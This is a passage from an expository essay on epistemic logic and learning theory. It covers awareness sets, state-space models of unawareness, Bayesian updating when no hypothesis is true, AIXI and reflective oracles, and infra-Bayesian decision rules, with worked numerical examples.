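Artemov uses the same two worlds without an awareness set. In his epistemic models, a sentence can be true at every accessible world and still be unknown, so he adds "Ann does not know Q" to both worlds. But his worlds satisfy S5, which includes negative introspection, so Ann knows that she does not know Q. That is hard to reconcile with her never having thought of Q.

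Critics object that the modeller stipulates what is in the awareness set. Ann's set contains every sentence in a certain vocabulary, so she knows everything in that vocabulary that follows from her information. This suits Ann but not Nina, who understands the word "composite" but doesn't know that 8,633 is composite. To describe Nina, the modeller has to leave "8,633 is composite" out of her awareness set by hand. With enough exclusions, the modeller can limit an agent's knowledge to any selection of the sentences she implicitly knows, so an awareness set is as arbitrary as a collection of impossible worlds.

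Lorini and Song (2022) answer part of this objection by calculating awareness from the agent's belief base, the sentences she explicitly believes. The modeller no longer has to choose the awareness set separately, but still has to specify the belief base. Their logic can express everything that the vocabulary-based version can. Deciding whether a sentence in it could be true is PSPACE-complete, as it is for many standard logics of knowledge for several agents.

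Jago has a different worry, about what awareness is. If it means having the right mental vocabulary, belief does not require it. Suppose Anna describes her poor eye health to Cath, whom she thinks of as the hospital doctor who knows about eyes. Anna lacks the concept of an ophthalmologist, at least as an item in her mental vocabulary. Yet we can truly say that Anna believes Cath is an ophthalmologist, "although she wouldn't put it like that".

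Jago prefers to treat concepts as abilities to draw distinctions, and Anna has these abilities. But some limit is needed. Stalnaker pointed out that William III believed in 1700 that war with France could be avoided, and it would be strange to add that he believed nuclear war could be avoided. An ability to sort objects is too coarse to supply that limit, because anyone who can pick out red things can also pick out things that are red and either red or magnetic. These are the same things, so a person can do this without knowing anything about magnetism. Jago therefore requires an ability to identify the exact states that determine whether a concept applies.

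*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) applies a similar idea to ignorance. In its model, every sentence has a topic, and an agent is ignorant whether p if she does not grasp the topic of p or if p is true at some accessible worlds and false at others. Let p be "England can avoid war with France" and q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". Then p is logically equivalent to "p and (q or not-q)". William is not ignorant whether p, but he is ignorant whether the longer sentence is true because he does not grasp the topic of q.

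They prove that three forms of omniscience fail in this model. An agent can be ignorant of what follows from a sentence without being ignorant of the sentence itself. She can also be ignorant of a logical truth, or of only one of two equivalent sentences. The first failure does not depend on grasping, because it already occurs in ordinary Kripke models. Someone who knows that a contradiction is false is not ignorant of whether it is true, yet the contradiction implies every sentence, including those she is ignorant of. The other two failures do depend on grasping, and they occur only for topics that the agent does not grasp. In this logic, an agent who grasps the topic of a logical truth is never ignorant of it, however long its shortest proof.

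### Why ordinary state spaces cannot represent unawareness

Awareness sets contain sentences, but economists usually work with events, which are sets of states. Economists have a practical interest in unawareness because people who draw up contracts cannot provide for what they have not foreseen. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) mentions the economist Oliver Hart, who did not foresee that city regulations might rule out the place where he planned to put his driveway.

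Dropping negative introspection seems at first to be enough. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, Watson is in a house with a dog that would bark at a human intruder and a cat that would howl at a canine one. If either animal makes a noise, Watson realizes what has happened. One night there is no intruder and no noise, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three states possible: a human intruder, a canine intruder and no intruder. He does not know that there is a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it, because one of the states he considers possible is the one where the dog barks and he does know.

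This looks like unawareness of a human intruder. But Watson is unaware of an intruder only in the quiet state, so the event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same set of states as "there is no intruder". In every state, Watson knows that he does not know there is no intruder. He is therefore aware of that event, and so of his own unawareness of a human intruder.

Dekel and colleagues rule this out with three axioms. U(E) is the set of states where the agent is unaware of event E, and ¬ denotes the complement of a set.

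| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)) | An agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it |
| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | If she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of it |

Unawareness here means failing to foresee a possibility. A doctor in 1948 did not foresee AIDS, but if somebody had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know.

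Let Ω be the set of all states. The theorem states that if an agent always knows Ω, she is never unaware of anything. This is the event version of necessitation. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is unaware of U(E).
2. By plausibility, she does not know that she does not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, she does not know U(E) at any state. So "she does not know U(E)" is true everywhere, which makes it the event Ω.
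4. Hence she does not know Ω, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose we drop necessitation and assume instead that an agent who knows an event also knows any event that contains it. Since Ω contains every event, an agent who does not know Ω knows nothing. So an agent who is unaware of even one event knows nothing.

Dropping both assumptions does not help much. Dekel and colleagues prove a second theorem from a weaker principle, that an agent who is aware of an event E knows obvious tautologies about it, such as "E implies E". In a standard state space, these tautologies are all the same event, Ω. An agent who is unaware of even one event does not know Ω, so she is unaware of every event and again knows nothing.

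The proof assumes that each statement is either true or false at every state, and that whether an agent knows a statement depends only on the set of states where it is true. Awareness logic gives up the second assumption. In the coin example, Q and "the coin will land heads or tails" are true at exactly the same worlds, but Ann knows only one of them.

### Spaces with different vocabularies

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, give up the first assumption instead. They replace the single state space with a lattice of spaces, ordered by how much their states can describe. For Ann's bet there are four spaces. One describes both the coin and Q, one only the coin, one only Q, and one neither. Every state in a richer space has a counterpart in each poorer space, and the counterpart leaves out whatever the poorer space cannot describe.

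Suppose the coin will land heads. The actual state belongs to the richest space, and both "heads" and Q are true in that state. But the states Ann considers possible, "heads" and "tails", belong to the space that describes only the coin.

1. Q is neither true nor false at Ann's two states, so she does not know Q.
2. "Ann does not know Q" is true or false only at states whose vocabulary includes Q. So she does not know this either, and she is unaware of Q.
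3. "The coin will land heads or tails" is true at both her states, so she knows it.

All three axioms hold in this model, and the proof of the theorem fails at its third step. Ann still never knows she is unaware of Q, but the event "Ann does not know that she is unaware of Q" now includes only the states that can describe Q. She can fail to know that event and still know what is true at every state in every space. The model therefore keeps both necessitation and the principle that knowledge extends to larger events.

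Several spaces are needed because people can be unaware of different things, and can reason about what others are unaware of. Heifetz and colleagues describe the owner of a firm worth 100, who knows that a lawsuit may lower its value but has never thought of a possible innovation that would raise it. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. At a price of 100, the owner sees only that the firm might be worth less, and the buyer only that it might be worth more, so both are happy to trade. In standard models, common knowledge of rationality rules out purely speculative trade of this kind.

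With three basic facts, and leaving aside what the agents know, a standard model has eight states. The lattice that replaces it has 27, since each fact can be true, false or missing. Ann does not have to survey them all, because her space contains only what she has considered. But within that space she still knows everything that follows from her information.

Some economists and philosophers think that a single state space can be enough to model unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary state spaces may be inadequate for only one of them. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) replies that an agent who is unaware of something violates necessitation, so nobody can use that principle to refute the standard model, and proposes a revised version that allows real unawareness.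 But the second theorem does not use necessitation, so any standard model with real unawareness must violate one of the three axioms or the principle about obvious tautologies. The tautology principle is hard to give up, since anyone who has thought about rain surely knows that if it is raining, it is raining.

Heifetz and colleagues also assume that the actual state, restricted to the agent's vocabulary, is among the states she considers possible. Ann satisfies this condition because the coin will land heads or tails. Ava would violate it if her second card were a green joker. She has words for "red" and "black" and is certain that one of them applies, but both are false at the actual state. She has a false belief about a question she has considered, and adding the word "joker" to a richer space would not make the actual state one of her possibilities.

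## When the true world is outside the agent's hypotheses

Ava could easily have avoided her mistake about the green joker by giving even a tiny credence to the deck containing odd cards. Turning one over would then have raised that credence. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain in *Embedded World-Models* why satisfying realizability by adding enough hypotheses is much harder for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to model.

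### Why an agent cannot model all of its world

A program that plays noughts and crosses can store every position and work out where each move leads. It is much larger than the game, and it is not on the board. An agent inside its world is smaller than that world and is part of what it has to model. *Embedded Agency* noted that the agent's complete model of itself would be as big as the whole agent, which leaves no room for anything else.

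Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent could contain the right model of a very large world by storing a short description of it, such as the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, from which everything else would follow. But to update by Bayes' rule, the agent has to know how probable each hypothesis makes what it has just seen. It can't know this if it can't work out what its physics implies about the next minute. Compressing the model therefore satisfies realizability only for an agent that is already logically omniscient.

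Even an agent with unlimited memory would face another difficulty. Suppose a cartographer wants to map a road that is still being built, and the builders plan to look at her map and choose a different route. Any map she draws will be wrong, because the map is part of the world and changing it also changes the road.

People manage with approximate models of the world and of themselves. They think about tables and chairs, not particles, and switch to a more detailed model when they need one, even if the two models contradict each other. So it matters how Bayesian updating behaves when every hypothesis is at best approximately right.

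### What Bayes' rule still guarantees

One guarantee about an agent's log loss still holds when the true world is outside its hypotheses. Suppose the agent states a probability for each possible observation before making it. Its log loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what it then saw, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 1 gives 0. Because the probabilities of successive observations multiply, the losses add up, and the total loss on a body of evidence E is −log₂ P(E).

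Now take any hypothesis h with prior credence P(h):

1. P(E) is the sum, over all the agent's hypotheses, of each one's prior times the probability it gave to E.
2. The term for h is part of this sum, so P(E) is at least P(h) × P(E | h).
3. Taking −log₂ of both sides, the agent's total loss is at most the loss of h plus −log₂ P(h).

If a hypothesis h has a prior of 1/1024, the agent's total log loss is at most 10 bits more than h's, whether the agent makes a hundred predictions or a billion. The proof doesn't assume that any hypothesis is true. MIRI compares the hypotheses to experts. The agent trusts an expert more whenever that expert predicts better than the agent did, so it ends up copying that expert before its extra loss exceeds the bound.

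But the guarantee only compares the agent with its own hypotheses. If they all predict badly, the agent may too. If they all give probability 0 to what happens, as Ava's did to the green joker, the loss is infinite and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero.

People also want more from their beliefs than good predictions. Without realizability, according to MIRI, an agent's credences can oscillate forever, and its probabilities may not be calibrated, which means things it calls 75% likely may not happen 75% of the time. Its estimates of averages and of latent variables (quantities it cannot observe directly) can be badly wrong, as can its beliefs about what causes what. For example, an agent whose hypotheses leave out the weather may predict wet streets quite accurately from the number of umbrellas. It might then expect an umbrella ban to keep the streets dry.

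### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about a coin. Under "mostly heads", it lands heads with probability 0.75, and under "mostly tails", it lands heads with probability 0.25. The agent starts with a credence of 1/2 in each, but the coin is fair.

Each head is three times as probable under "mostly heads" as under "mostly tails", so it multiplies the odds for "mostly heads" by 3. Each tail divides them by 3. After any number of tosses, the odds are 3 to the power of (heads minus tails).

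| Heads | Tails | Odds for "mostly heads" | Predicted chance that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 9 to 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 12 | 1 to 9 | 30% |
| 100 | 90 | 59,049 to 1 | 75% |
| 500 | 507 | 1 to 2,187 | 25% |

Getting 100 heads and 90 tails is unremarkable for a fair coin, yet it makes the agent almost certain of a false hypothesis. The lead of heads over tails goes up or down by one with each toss, and such a random walk returns to every whole number infinitely often. The agent therefore becomes almost certain of "mostly heads", then of "mostly tails", and so on without end.

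More evidence makes the swings larger. After 10,000 tosses, the average gap between heads and tails is about 80, which corresponds to odds of more than 10³⁸ to 1. There is a 96% chance that the odds favour one of the two false hypotheses by at least 729 to 1. The agent is also badly calibrated, because heads comes up half the time when it predicts heads with 75% probability.

The log-loss bound holds throughout. Over the 190 tosses in the fourth row, "mostly heads" loses 221.5 bits and the agent loses 222.5, which is 1 bit more, the most the bound allows for a hypothesis with a prior of 1/2. But somebody who gave heads a probability of 50% every time would have lost only 190 bits, and the gap between the agent's loss and theirs grows by about a fifth of a bit per toss.

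The agent started with equal credences in its two hypotheses, so its first prediction gave heads a probability of 50%, which was exactly right. Updating made its later predictions worse, because Bayes' rule moves credence towards whichever single hypothesis has done best so far, even when a fixed mixture of the hypotheses would do better.

If the agent also considers the hypothesis that the coin is fair, with a prior of only 1/1024, then after the same 190 tosses the odds are about six million to one in favour of the coin being fair. Adding precise hypotheses until the truth is among them is the more familiar response. An agent that cannot list every precise possibility might instead use hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified.

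### A hypothesis for every program

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, takes this response as far as computable hypotheses allow. Its prior comes from using coin flips to choose a program for a universal computer, one that can run any program. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs get more weight. The programs can use further coin flips as a source of randomness, so "the coin is fair" is a hypothesis with a fairly high prior. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward according to this weighted mixture of programs.

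The log-loss bound guarantees that AIXI's predictions lose at most n bits more than those of any n-bit program, even if no program matches the world. MIRI therefore argues that AIXI really assumes that its competitors are computable, not that the world is.

AIXI's actions have no similar guarantee. AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn from its own prior, but this is true almost by definition. A more substantial theorem covers a modified version that uses Thompson sampling, where the agent sometimes picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credence, and acts on it for a while. This version becomes nearly optimal in the long run in any environment that a program with random bits could produce. Both results assume realizability, which fails if the environment contains another AIXI, because no program can compute what AIXI does.

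### Players who have to predict each other

Game theorists have to deal with this case because each player's world includes the other players. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues trace the problem to a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. The theorem applies to players who repeat the same game indefinitely and who each give some positive credence, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others are really using. These players learn to predict one another, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

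The difficulty is to find a set of strategies for which this is possible. Suppose Ines and Theo each have a list of strategies that the other might be using. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why they cannot just add whatever is missing:

1. Ines works out her best strategy from her credences about Theo. It is not on Theo's list.
2. Theo adds it. This changes his credences, so his best strategy may change to one that is not on Ines's list.
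3. Ines adds that one, and her own best strategy may change again.

The lists would have to include, from the start, the best strategies for players who use those lists. Some short lists meet this condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate. One suitable list for this game contains every strategy that cooperates until a fixed round or until another player defects, and then defects forever. A list of all possible strategies is too long, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each of them a positive credence.

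Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that rational players may be unable to learn to predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A rational player randomizes only if both sides have the same expected payoff. If we change the payoffs by tiny random amounts, the probability of an exact tie is zero, so neither player randomizes. But then a player who had learned to predict the other would win every round, and the loser would no longer be choosing rationally.

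### Reflective oracles

Ines and Theo cannot solve this problem by simulating each other, because her simulation of him would include his simulation of her, and so on. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this regress with a reflective oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle can determine whether a program will halt, but not whether a program that consults the same oracle will. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it, of the form "Does this program, given this input, output heads with a probability greater than p?"

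- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers prevent contradictions like the road map's. For example, a program could query whether it will output heads with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite.

1. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs tails, so the answer is wrong.
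2. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs heads, so the answer is wrong again.
3. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with a probability of exactly 1/2. The oracle is then allowed to answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

(For programs that may never halt, the definition is more complicated, and the oracle has some freedom in assigning the missing probability.)

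Wyeth and colleagues consider all the strategies that a program with access to one such oracle can compute. These include every computable strategy, a mixture that gives positive weight to each strategy in the set, and a best strategy for a player whose credences match that mixture. So Ines and Theo can both use this set and have a grain of truth about each other. If they play matching pennies repeatedly and care little about future rounds, each ends up showing heads about half the time. Foster and Young's argument does not apply, because the set does not allow arbitrary random changes to the payoffs, and the oracle's answers about programs that never halt, which are not fully determined, can make two expected payoffs exactly equal.

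Even when the players do not know what game they are in, Thompson sampling leads each of them towards a nearly best response to the others. These strategies are also limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of approximations that converges on the right answer, though it may never be possible to tell how close the latest one is.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the repair to agents that predict their own actions as well as what they observe. It also introduces another kind of oracle, which answers questions about the predictions of a mixture whose hypotheses can consult the oracle. The paper proves that such an oracle exists, and that the mixture's predictions converge to the truth in any universe covered by the hypotheses. But unlike agents that use reflective oracles, all agents that use this oracle must have the same prior and can plan only a limited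 number of steps ahead.

Even with a grain of truth, an agent can act badly. An agent convinced that opening a certain door would be fatal will never open it, so it will never get the evidence that would correct the mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that any fixed way of acting can be optimal for an agent with suitably dogmatic beliefs of this kind.

The agents must also all consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It resembles the assumption that a Kripke model is common knowledge, because in both cases the agents' views of one another are compatible before they have observed anything.

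### AIXI as part of its own predictions

A simpler idea is to leave out oracles and have AIXI predict its own actions. Standard AIXI acts on its environment from outside, like a person playing a video game who never wonders whether the game is simulating them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version they call joint AIXI, which applies the mixture of all programs to the whole sequence of actions and observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail.

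No program can compute AIXI's actions, so no hypothesis matches the whole sequence of actions and observations. A hypothesis's weight also depends on how well it predicts those actions, so one that describes the environment correctly can lose weight for mispredicting what the agent does.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn one of the simplest possible environments, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some infinite sequences of choices, joint AIXI never settles on the prediction that the reward will equal the choice, and the probability it assigns to the rewards as a whole falls to zero, so its total log loss on them grows without limit. Standard AIXI's total loss stays below a fixed limit because "the reward equals the choice" is one of its hypotheses about the environment.

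Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that the mixture gives to the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalization corrects this by dividing each probability by their sum. If the mixture gives 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.1 to the wrong one, normalization divides both by 0.7, which raises the first to about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter show that after this correction, the probability of the correct next observation approaches 1 in every deterministic environment that the theory covers, whatever the agent does. Together, the two theorems show that the original mixture goes wrong in the simple environment because it keeps assigning some probability to the sequence ending, not to the wrong reward. It is an open question whether normalization also helps in environments with an element of chance, but Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

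The failure also depends on a worst-case choice of actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce a sequence that misleads it, so it is unknown whether it would learn to act well in ordinary environments. Wyeth and Hutter prefer the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, which avoids the problem because its hypotheses cover its own actions, though they consider that version's unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

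### An ideal that nobody can run

That limitation matters here because these agents know every consequence of their beliefs. The repair restores realizability, meaning that the true world is again among the agent's hypotheses, but it does so by assuming even more logical omniscience. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that any practical approximation will probably lack a grain of truth, meaning that it will give the true world zero prior probability, and that nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain.

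Demski's reply bears on the general defence of idealization. In MIRI's essay, he imagines a programmer who complains that nobody could run a theorist's model. The theorist answers that the model is meant to help us understand something that also matters for programs people can run. Demski mostly agrees with the theorist, but adds that what makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it should explain. AIXI may help us understand agents that do roughly Bayesian updating over a roughly adequate set of hypotheses, but an agent inside its world also has to solve different kinds of problems, such as how to represent itself.

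In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, the pseudonymous AI Alignment Forum writer nostalgebraist doubts that an embedded version of a theory like AIXI is worth wanting. Such theories rank all practical strategies by a method that none of those strategies could carry out, but any agent we build is itself one of those strategies. If averaging over many models is a good idea, some practical strategy already does any averaging that a computer can do, and the theory describes only the extra benefit of averaging in a way no computer can. Similarly, a strong chess player may choose the same moves as someone who consulted every possible player and weighted their advice by past results, without following that procedure even approximately.

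One commenter objected that chess programs do approximate an ideal. Perfect play would require searching every line to the end of the game, and a program that searches a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays quite well. nostalgebraist answered that there are many ways to approach the same ideal, and that the ideal does not explain why some work better than others. For example, the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … and the series that John Machin used in 1706 both converge to π, but ten terms of the first give about 3.04, while ten terms of Machin's are correct to more than ten decimal places.

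Another commenter pointed out that agents with reflective oracles are not judged from the standpoint of a more powerful agent, since the theory applies to agents as powerful as those it describes. nostalgebraist accepted this but thought it didn't help with weaker agents. The theory can explain why an AIXI with a reflective oracle is well designed, but it can't be used to judge whether a real robot is.

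This seems right about the convergence theorems, which need a set of hypotheses that no real robot could use. It is less convincing about the log-loss bound, which also applies to a short list. A weather service can run ten forecasting programs. If it starts with equal trust in each and updates by Bayes' rule, its total log loss will be at most about 3.3 bits more than that of the best program. But if none of the programs is right, its trust can keep shifting between them forever.

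## Hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified

The weather service could add a vaguer hypothesis to its list, for example that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60% every day. This is easier to get right than an exact forecast, because the chance can vary within that range for reasons the service does not understand. Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice that uses such hypotheses.

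### A rule for every second bit

Suppose a machine prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. An agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0 but has no idea how the machine chooses the odd-numbered ones. A precise hypothesis gives a probability to every finite string of bits, so the agent would have to invent something about the odd bits, such as that they are fair coin tosses. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis here is instead the set of all probability distributions in which every even-numbered bit is certain to be 0. The odd bits are fair coin tosses in one of these distributions, all 1s in another, and the binary digits of π in a third.

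This is a credal set, meaning a closed convex set of distributions with at least one member:

- It has a member, since one distribution makes every bit certain to be 0.
- It is convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. If two distributions both give probability 1 to a bit being 0, so does their average.
- It is closed, which means that if a series of members approaches a limit, the limit is a member too. Each of them gives probability 1 to an even bit being 0, so the limit does as well.

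The agent could also suppose that the even bits are fair tosses, whatever came before them. Then for any string that ends just before an even position, P(string, then 0) = ½ × P(string). Averages and limits preserve equations of this form, so this hypothesis is a credal set too. Like one of Levesque's situations, it leaves some questions unsettled, but it gives exact probabilities for others.

Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight. Models that represent it by sets of distributions have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), and the name "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Infra-Bayesianism adds an account of how an agent can learn such hypotheses while acting on them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household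 robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the objects it moves, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it, who may also react to its earlier actions.

### Choosing by the worst case

With a set of distributions, a plan no longer has a single expected value. Infra-Bayesians use the lowest one, the lower expectation. For a credal set Ψ and a payoff f:

E_Ψ[f] = the minimum of E_μ[f] over all distributions μ in Ψ

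The agent chooses the plan with the highest lower expectation. This is the maximin rule.

Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins £1 if the next bit is 0 and loses £1 if it is 1. At an even position, every distribution in the set gives an expected gain of £1. At an odd position, some distribution makes the bit certain to be 1, so the lower expectation is −£1. Betting on 1 is no better, because another distribution makes the bit certain to be 0. So the agent bets on the even bits and declines to bet on the odd ones.

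*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a gambling machine with two arms. Each arm pays 1 or nothing. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism sets the chance of a payout before each pull, always within a fixed range.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a payout | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
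| Lower expectation | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Most it can fall short of the other arm, per pull | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian must first choose a prior over the chances. A prior concentrated on 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 favours arm 1, but a uniform prior favours arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. So a Bayesian need not do worse here, but the infra-Bayesian needs only the ranges to choose an arm.

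This agent does not learn from its pulls. Even if arm 1 pays more often a thousand times in a row, it stays with arm 2, because the mechanism might lower arm 1's chances as soon as the agent switches.

### Value from branches that did not happen

The maximin rule causes problems when new information arrives. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a street market opens at the harbour or in the square. Lena has a stall at the market. Her customers will be either all tourists or all locals, and she has no basis for giving either a probability. At the harbour she can sell only postcards, which bring in £100 from tourists and nothing from locals. In the square she can sell either coffee, which brings in £40 from either group, or newspapers, which bring in £60 from locals and nothing from tourists.

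Before the toss, her two plans for the square have these expected values:

| Plan for the square | If tourists come | If locals come | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | ½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = £70 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 40 = £20 | £20 |
| Newspapers | ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = £50 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 60 = £30 | £30 |

Lena plans to sell newspapers. The coin toss then selects the square. If she now considers only what can still happen, coffee brings in at least £40 and newspapers may bring in nothing, so she switches to coffee. She could have predicted this switch before the toss, when she thought it would be a mistake.

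Her plan changes because she no longer includes the harbour in her calculation. Before the toss, tourists were better for her overall than locals because of the postcards, so locals were the worst case. After the toss, tourists are the worst case for newspaper sales.

Infra-Bayesians prevent such reversals by representing each possibility as a pair (m, b). The measure m works like a probability distribution, except that its total need not be 1. The offset b is an amount of value. A plan with payoff f is worth m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of its payoffs weighted by m. Its lower expectation is the lowest of these values over all the pairs in the set. When evidence arrives, the agent updates the set as follows:

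1. In each measure, delete the branches that the evidence rules out, without rescaling the rest.
2. Add to each offset the value that the agent's plan would have earned in the deleted branches.
3. Shift and rescale all the pairs together, so that a payoff of 0 everywhere has a lower expectation of 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has a lower expectation of 1.

If L is 1 on branches that fit the evidence and 0 on the others, the first two steps turn (m, b) into (m × L, b + m((1 − L) × f)).

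When the coin chooses the square, both pairs keep a measure of ½ on the square. The pair for tourists gets an offset of £50, and the pair for locals gets £0. Coffee is then worth ½ × 40 + 50 = £70 under the tourist pair and ½ × 40 + 0 = £20 under the local pair, the same figures as before the toss. The same holds for newspapers, so Lena keeps to her plan. The third step treats every pair alike, so it does not change which plan is best.

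The measures also record how well each distribution predicted the evidence. If one distribution gave the evidence a probability of ½ and another gave it 1/100, applying Bayes' rule to each separately would rescale both totals to 1 and lose this difference. With only one pair, the offset adds the same amount to every plan's value, and the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

Under the rule, postcards that Lena can no longer sell affect what she sells now. This may seem odd, but the argument for the rule is that it lets an agent carry out the plan it judged best at the start, as Bayes' rule does for an agent with precise credences. A drawback is that the offset depends on payoffs, so Lena's updated epistemic state reflects what she wants as well as what she has learned, and somebody with the same evidence but different aims would update differently.

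Philosophers who use sets of distributions have not settled on an update rule either. *Ambiguity coherence and performance* (2025) compares three rules and finds problems with one called Alpha Cut, which discards the distributions that gave the evidence too low a probability and then updates the rest.

### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian agent that learns from rewards. A credal set can have infinitely many members, but the lowest value always occurs at one of its corners, so the agent stores only the corners. The first two steps of the update never create new corners. The agent can combine hypotheses by averaging them with weights, as a Bayesian would, or by putting them into one set without weights, so that only the worst counts. At each step it computes the lower expectation of every policy on a list and follows the policy with the highest. When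 the researchers gave the agent a single pair, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

Their main experiment uses another machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a safe world, there is nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary credences about which arm pays more but does not assign probabilities to the world being safe or risky. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knows which world it is in.

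| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% for "risky" | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% for "risky" | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% for "risky" | 0.4 |

(A greedy agent always picks the arm with the highest expected reward. Bayesians that used Thompson sampling did about as badly with the wrong prior.)

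The reported regrets fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of the large loss. The trapped arm would then have an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 per pull, 9.6 less than the other arm, so a median regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm. A Bayesian who gives "risky" a credence of 1% expects 0.7 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.6 per pull from that arm, twice as much as from the other, and keeps pulling it until the large loss occurs.

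Aryal and colleagues chose this prior to be badly wrong, and the result depends on that choice. A Bayesian who knew which arm gives more reward would avoid that arm at any credence in "risky" above 4%, because 0.7 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.3. When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution increases its regret. Its median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm, at 0.4 each. The Bayesian's median regret of 0.4 does not reflect the rare risky worlds, but those add less than 10 to its average, since they make up 1% of worlds and the regret in each is at most 960.

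The program also handled Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing 1. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy α was above 55%, where both choices have the same average reward (10α = 11 − 10α). But the agent received a full description of the problem in advance, so this was not a test of partial hypotheses.

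All of these problems have finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, and only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next.

### What the theorems guarantee

The mathematical results cover much larger classes of hypotheses. In Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, learning becomes a repeated game against an adversary:

1. At the start, the adversary picks the true hypothesis h* from a class that the learner knows.
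2. In each round, the learner picks an arm.
3. The adversary picks any distribution that h* allows for that arm, and may take everything that has happened so far into account.
4. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward.

Let V* be the highest lower expectation that any arm has under h*. The regret after T rounds is then

R_T = T × V* − the expected total reward

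This compares the learner with the best guarantee that someone who knows h* could get, not with the best arm in hindsight. On the machine whose chances vary within fixed ranges, V* is 0.4, so an agent that always pulls arm 2 has no regret even if arm 1 would have paid more. Its regret can grow forever under the stricter standard used in the experiments.

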